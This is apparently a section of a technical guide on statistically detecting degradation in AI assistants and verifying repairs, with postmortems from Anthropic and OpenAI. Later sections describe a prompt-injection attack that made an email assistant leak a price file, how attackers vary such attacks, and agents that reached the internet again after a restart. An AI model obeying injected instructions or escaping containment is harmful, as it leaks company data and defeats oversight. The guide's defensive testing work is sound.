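One way to detect a change is to send the assistant the same test requests on a schedule, with simulated tools, and count the failures. Since the requests stay the same, a lasting change in the results points to the model, the harness or the provider's servers. But fixed requests can't reveal drift in what users ask, which *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) notes can also occur after release.

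A cheaper version needs only one token per request. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) describes a study that sent fixed prompts every hour to 189 model services from 10 providers and recorded the log probabilities of the next token. In just over four months, it found 37 suspected changes on 29 services. All but three affected open-weight models, whose users might expect the same published weights to behave consistently. Two providers replied that they couldn't share details, and one of them, Nebius AI, added that it makes changes regularly.

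Users notice failures that nobody thought to test, but the number of complaints also depends on the number of users. Advanced Television's *AI risk surface has shifted* (2026) reports an analysis of complaints on the outage site Downdetector, in which analysts flagged any day when a service had more than ten times its median number of complaints. Four AI apps together had six such days in the first quarter of 2025 and 51 in the first quarter of 2026. Claude accounted for 39 of the 51, but it had almost no complaints until mid-July 2025, which lowered its median for the whole period, so some of those days may reflect growth in use. Dividing complaints by the number of requests would help separate growth in use from a higher failure rate.

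A classifier's scores can shift before there are enough failures to count. If the SOC's mail model scores 10,000 messages a day, with an average of 0.040 and a standard deviation of 0.10, the daily average should nearly always stay within 0.003 of 0.040. An average of 0.045 would stand out even if no message had passed the alert threshold. The high average might only come from an update to the mail model, so the SOC should rescore some stored messages before it blames the assistant.

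Microsoft warns that companies without such signals may first hear of an AI incident from customers or social media. Saul advises teams to write down beforehand how each system degrades and what drift looks like.

### Control charts and cumulative sums

A team that checks for changes every day needs a rule for how large a change must be before it investigates. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) frames this as a trade-off between false alarms, missed changes and the cost of queries.

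The control chart, which Walter Shewhart invented for factories in the 1920s, plots a daily count against a fixed limit. If the company runs n test requests a day and a share p of them normally fails, the usual upper limit is three standard deviations above the average:

limit = np + 3√(np(1 − p))

With 400 requests a day and a failure rate of 0.5%, the average is 2 failures a day and the chart's limit is 6.2, so 7 failures in a day raise an alarm. If the failure rate hasn't changed, a false alarm occurs about once every seven months. If the rate doubles to 1%, the alarm takes nine days on average, because the chart doesn't combine counts from different days.

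A cumulative-sum test, which E. S. Page published in 1954, adds up small excesses over several days:

Cᵢ = max(0, Cᵢ₋₁ + xᵢ − 3)

Here xᵢ is the number of failures on day i, and 3 is halfway between the 2 failures expected at the old rate and the 4 expected if it doubles. The sum never falls below zero, so a long good spell can't hide a later problem. In this example, a sum of 5 raises an alarm:

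| Day | Failures | Failures minus 3 | Cumulative sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | −1 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | −2 | 0 |
| 3 | 4 | +1 | 1 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| 5 | 5 | +2 | 3 |
| 6 | 4 | +1 | 4 |
| 7 | 4 | +1 | 5, alarm |

No day reached 7 failures, so the control chart would not have raised an alarm. The cumulative sum detects a doubling of the failure rate after about five days on average, with a false alarm roughly every six months. It isn't needed for a large jump, because both methods would almost certainly raise an alarm on the first day if the failure rate rose to 5%.

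These figures assume that the requests fail independently. One slow file server can make twenty requests fail together, so the company should set its limits from its own records. The old rate may also be a poor guide for agents that learn or face changing inputs, according to research that *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* cites. Updating the old rate every week isn't safe, because a slow decline in performance would then look normal.

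### How many outputs a comparison needs

When a company wants to compare two periods, such as the month before an update and the month after, it can calculate in advance how many outputs it needs from each:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two failure rates. The 1.96 allows a 5% chance of reporting a change when there is none (5% significance), and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real one (80% power).

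| Rise in the failure rate | Outputs needed in each period |
|---|---|
| 0.5% to 5% | Roughly 200 |
| 0.5% to 1% | About 4,700 |
| 0.5% to 0.6% | About 86,000 |

At 400 test requests a day, collecting 4,700 outputs takes about 12 days. The cumulative sum needed only about 2,100 outputs on average because it treats the old failure rate as known, which is reasonable only if there is a long record of that rate.

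### Anthropic's three overlapping bugs

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) shows how hard it can be to notice a real decline in quality. Users began to complain about Claude's answers in early August 2025, but at first Anthropic couldn't distinguish the complaints from normal variation in feedback. It opened an investigation in late August, when the complaints had become more frequent and persistent, and found three bugs in the systems that run its models.

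| Bug | Began | Effect | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| The system sent some requests to servers meant for very long inputs | 5 August | Worse answers from Sonnet 4 | New routing from 4 September |
| A wrong setting made unlikely tokens likely | 25 August | Thai or Chinese characters in English answers, obvious syntax errors in code | Rolled back on 2 September |
| A change to token selection triggered a compiler bug | 25–26 August | The likeliest token sometimes dropped out of the choice | Rolled back on 4 and 12 September |

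Willison quotes an earlier notice about Claude Opus 4.1, which gave worse answers for 56.5 hours. The notice listed "lower intelligence", malformed responses and trouble with tool calls, all of which also occur occasionally in a healthy system.

Anthropic's evaluations missed the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. The routing bug also affected only 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests at first. In an invented example, a healthy server fails 5% of test tasks and a wrong server fails 20%. Sending 0.8% of requests to the wrong server would raise the overall failure rate from 5% to 5.12%, and detecting that change would take more than 500,000 tasks in each period being compared. In the worst hour, on 31 August, 16% of requests were misrouted. That would raise the example's failure rate to 7.4%, which could be detected with about 1,600 tasks per period.

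Some users could be affected much more than the average suggests, because once a request had gone to a wrong server, later requests in the same conversation usually went there too. About 30% of active Claude Code users had at least one misrouted message, while others saw nothing unusual, so the complaints were contradictory. Complaints jumped on 29 August, when a routine load-balancing change sent more requests to the wrong servers, but Anthropic didn't immediately connect the two. Marking every deployment on a chart of complaints would make such a link easier to see.

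Privacy rules slowed the diagnosis. Anthropic limits when engineers can read users' conversations, especially those that users haven't submitted as feedback, so the engineers lacked many of the examples they needed to reproduce the bugs. Users helped by describing specific failures.

The stray characters were probably the easiest symptom to tell from normal variation because models that are working properly almost never produce them. If one English answer in a million normally contains a Thai word, the chance of two or more such answers in 10,000 is about 1 in 20,000. Two extra mediocre answers in 10,000 would be well within normal variation. Anthropic has since added a test for unexpected characters to its deployment process.

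The compiler bug came and went depending on batch size and even on whether debugging tools were on, so the same prompt could fail once and then work. A workaround that Anthropic added in December 2024 for a related problem had also hidden this deeper bug. Anthropic removed the workaround in August because it thought it had fixed the cause, and the bug emerged. Anthropic never reproduced the bug on Sonnet 4 but rolled back the change there anyway, which was sensible because undoing a change can take much less work than proving that it did harm.

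### Two later investigations

After the 2025 bugs, Anthropic promised more sensitive evaluations and continuous tests on its production systems. It still had trouble with a second decline in quality, which affected its coding agent Claude Code in spring 2026. *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* attributes the decline to three product changes made between 4 March and 16 April: a lower default for how long the model reasons, a bug that repeatedly deleted its earlier reasoning, and an instruction to write less.

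The deletion bug affected only sessions that had been idle for over an hour. Two unrelated experiments made the bug harder to reproduce at Anthropic, and confirming the cause took more than a week. The instruction to write less had passed several weeks of tests before a broader set of evaluations showed a 3% drop. If that was a fall from 60% to 57% of tasks solved, a reliable comparison would need about 4,200 tasks per version. Fortune (2026) quotes a user who welcomed the explanation but doubted that Anthropic had dealt with every problem.

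OpenAI investigated similar complaints about its coding agent Codex in October 2025. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025) reports several small causes and no single large one. Some older hardware performed slightly worse, and repeated summaries of long conversations made the agent less accurate. A bug that made it switch languages mid-sentence affected less than 0.25% of sessions. Users had also connected more tools over time, so part of the change was in how they used Codex.

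OpenAI moved all its staff to the same set-up as its customers and linked each complaint to the hardware that had handled the request. It also ruled out an accidental change that had added two newline characters to the tool descriptions in every request, because tests showed no effect on performance. A detector that looks only for changes would have flagged the extra characters, so after detecting a change, one still has to test whether failures have increased.

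Customers can't rely on providers to announce a decline promptly or explain it. When OpenAI posted *6.1 Sol Degraded Model Performance* (2026) on its status page on 27 October, it said only that it was investigating a potential issue. A company that ran its own test requests every day could have checked whether its assistant was affected.

### What a clean test proves

Suppose the company changes the assistant's instructions after the leak and then runs a test with no failures. If each run fails with probability p, the chance of n clean runs in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest failure rate still compatible with the result at 95% confidence is the one that makes this chance 5%:

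(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so:

p ≈ 3 / n

By the rule of three, n runs without a failure put the failure rate below about 3/n with 95% confidence, so 300 clean runs put it below about 1%. That doesn't show that a repair worked if the rate was already below 1%. If an assistant leaked a file once in 1,000 requests before the repair, 300 clean runs would occur 74% of the time (0.999³⁰⁰) even if the repair did nothing. Showing that the rate is below 1 in 1,000 takes about 3,000 clean runs.

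Much smaller tests can show that a common failure has become rarer. The assistant leaked the price file in 14 of 20 replays of Monday's context. If the true rate were still 70% after a repair, the chance of five replays without a leak would be only 0.2%, so five clean replays are enough to show an improvement. But they are also compatible with a leak rate of up to 45%, which would be unacceptable.

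A single failure in 300 runs raises the upper limit on the failure rate from 1% to about 1.6%, and the team has to count that failure. If the team instead adjusts the instructions and repeats the test until it gets 300 clean runs, a system that still fails 1% of the time has a 22% chance of passing within five attempts.

A repair can also look better than it is because teams usually act after a bad day. If the assistant averages two test failures a day and someone edits its instructions after a day with seven, there is a more than 99% chance that the next day will have fewer than seven, even if the edit did nothing. The company should compare the new version with the long-term rate, or run the old and new versions side by side on the same requests.

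### Testing variants of an attack

Three thousand clean runs of Monday's mailbox say little about an email with different wording. If the repair was a filter that blocks the exact hidden line, every run will pass, but an attacker can change one word and try again. The test therefore has to vary the attack:

- the wording and language of the instruction
- its location, such as an email, an attachment, a shared document or a saved note
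- its apparent author
- the way out, such as an attached file, a sharing link or prices pasted into the text

If an attack has four features that can vary, with four options for each, there are 256 possible variants. Testing many variants a few times each is better than testing a few variants many times. Suppose the team tests 30 variants ten times each and no attack succeeds. If each variant either always succeeds or never does, the 300 runs give only 30 independent results, and up to 10% of possible variants could still succeed. The 10% figure also assumes that the 30 variants are a fair sample of what attackers would write.

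Someone who didn't design the repair should write some of the variants and keep them secret until the final test. Otherwise the repair may look better than it is, as the detector PIGuard did on attacks from a collection that was partly in its training data. The test should also include harmless emails with genuine requests to forward a file, because an assistant that refused every request would pass all the attack tests.

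Permissions are easier to test than instructions. If the mail server blocks all attachments from the price folder to outside addresses, the wording of the attack no longer affects whether those files can be sent that way. The team can test the rule like ordinary software but still has to check sharing links and pasted text separately.

### Microsoft's three stages

Work on variants takes time, and the company can't leave the known attack open in the meantime. Microsoft's *Incident response readiness for AI systems* divides the repair into three stages. The last column applies them to the email assistant.

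| When | What Microsoft recommends | Email assistant |
|---|---|---|
| First hour | Block known bad inputs, turn on filters, restrict access | Block the malicious email, and stop the assistant from sending files to outsiders |
| First 24 hours | Extend the measures to related variants with automated analysis | Search every mailbox for similar hidden text |
| Following days or weeks | Fix the source, for example by updating classifiers or adjusting the model | Improve the injection filter and permanently narrow the assistant's permissions |

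Microsoft considers lists of blocked inputs necessary at first but useless as a permanent solution because adversaries adapt. It also recommends a watch period after each stage, with the criteria for ending it set in advance.

Microsoft doesn't say how long to watch after a repair, but the rule of three gives an estimate. If the assistant sends 500 attachments a day and used to leak one in 1,000, six days without a leak cover 3,000 attachments. There would be only a 5% chance of seeing no leaks in that time if the rate hadn't changed, so this is good evidence of improvement. Showing that the rate is below 1 in 10,000 would take 60 days without a leak. If monitoring detects only half of all leaks, both periods double.

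In 2025, Anthropic monitored its mitigations for a fairly short time before closing the incident. *Model output quality* (2025), its public log of the incident, records that the mitigations were in place by 12 September and that Anthropic closed the case on 17 September. After the 2026 decline, Anthropic added "soak periods" and gradual rollouts for changes that might make Claude less capable, which let it observe a change before every user has it.

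### Replaying the incident before restart

In their October 2026 practices, NIST, NSA and CISA advise organisations to verify and strengthen containment before letting an agent resume work. According to National Law Review, this includes checking that the improved controls would have caught the incident, for example by replaying the agent's trajectory. The agencies also want operators to test the monitors, logs, network limits and shutdown mechanisms, and to document the remaining risk they accept.

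This kind of replay tests the controls, whereas investigators looking for a cause use replays to test the model. The harness can feed the recorded tool calls to the new mail rule and check whether it blocks the price file. One run is enough for a fixed rule. If the control is a language model that judges each action, the team needs many runs, because the model's verdict may vary between them.

A recorded trajectory also can't show what the agent would do after the block. The assistant might paste the prices into its message instead. The team should therefore let the model continue freely from the blocked step many times, using simulated tools. In July, OpenAI's agents reached the internet again within a day of the restart, even though the package server had been patched.

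### Tests, real use and attackers

A clean replay or a quiet watch period is evidence that a repair worked only if the conditions resemble those the assistant will face. Microsoft (2026) makes this point about coding benchmarks, which measure a model in one environment while developers use it in another with their own tools. The company running the assistant can make its tests more realistic by drawing requests from recent real ones and using the same harness, model version and permissions that its staff use. It should add new requests regularly but keep some old ones so that results stay comparable with earlier months.

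A failure rate that is tolerable for accidental mix-ups may be far too high for injections, because an attacker can keep looking for the cases that still fail after a repair. If the repaired assistant confuses similar file names once in 10,000 requests, it will probably continue at about that rate until something in the system or the requests changes. But if each new injection variant has a 1% chance of working, an attacker who sends 100 independent variants has a 63% chance of at least one success, and can then use the successful variant against every company with the same assistant.

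Attackers may also stop for a while, which makes a repair look effective. Sixty days without a leak are not evidence that the repair works if nobody sent the assistant an injected email in that time. The SOC should count attempted attacks as well as days, and it can send harmless test injections throughout the watch period so that the repair is tested even when attackers are inactive.
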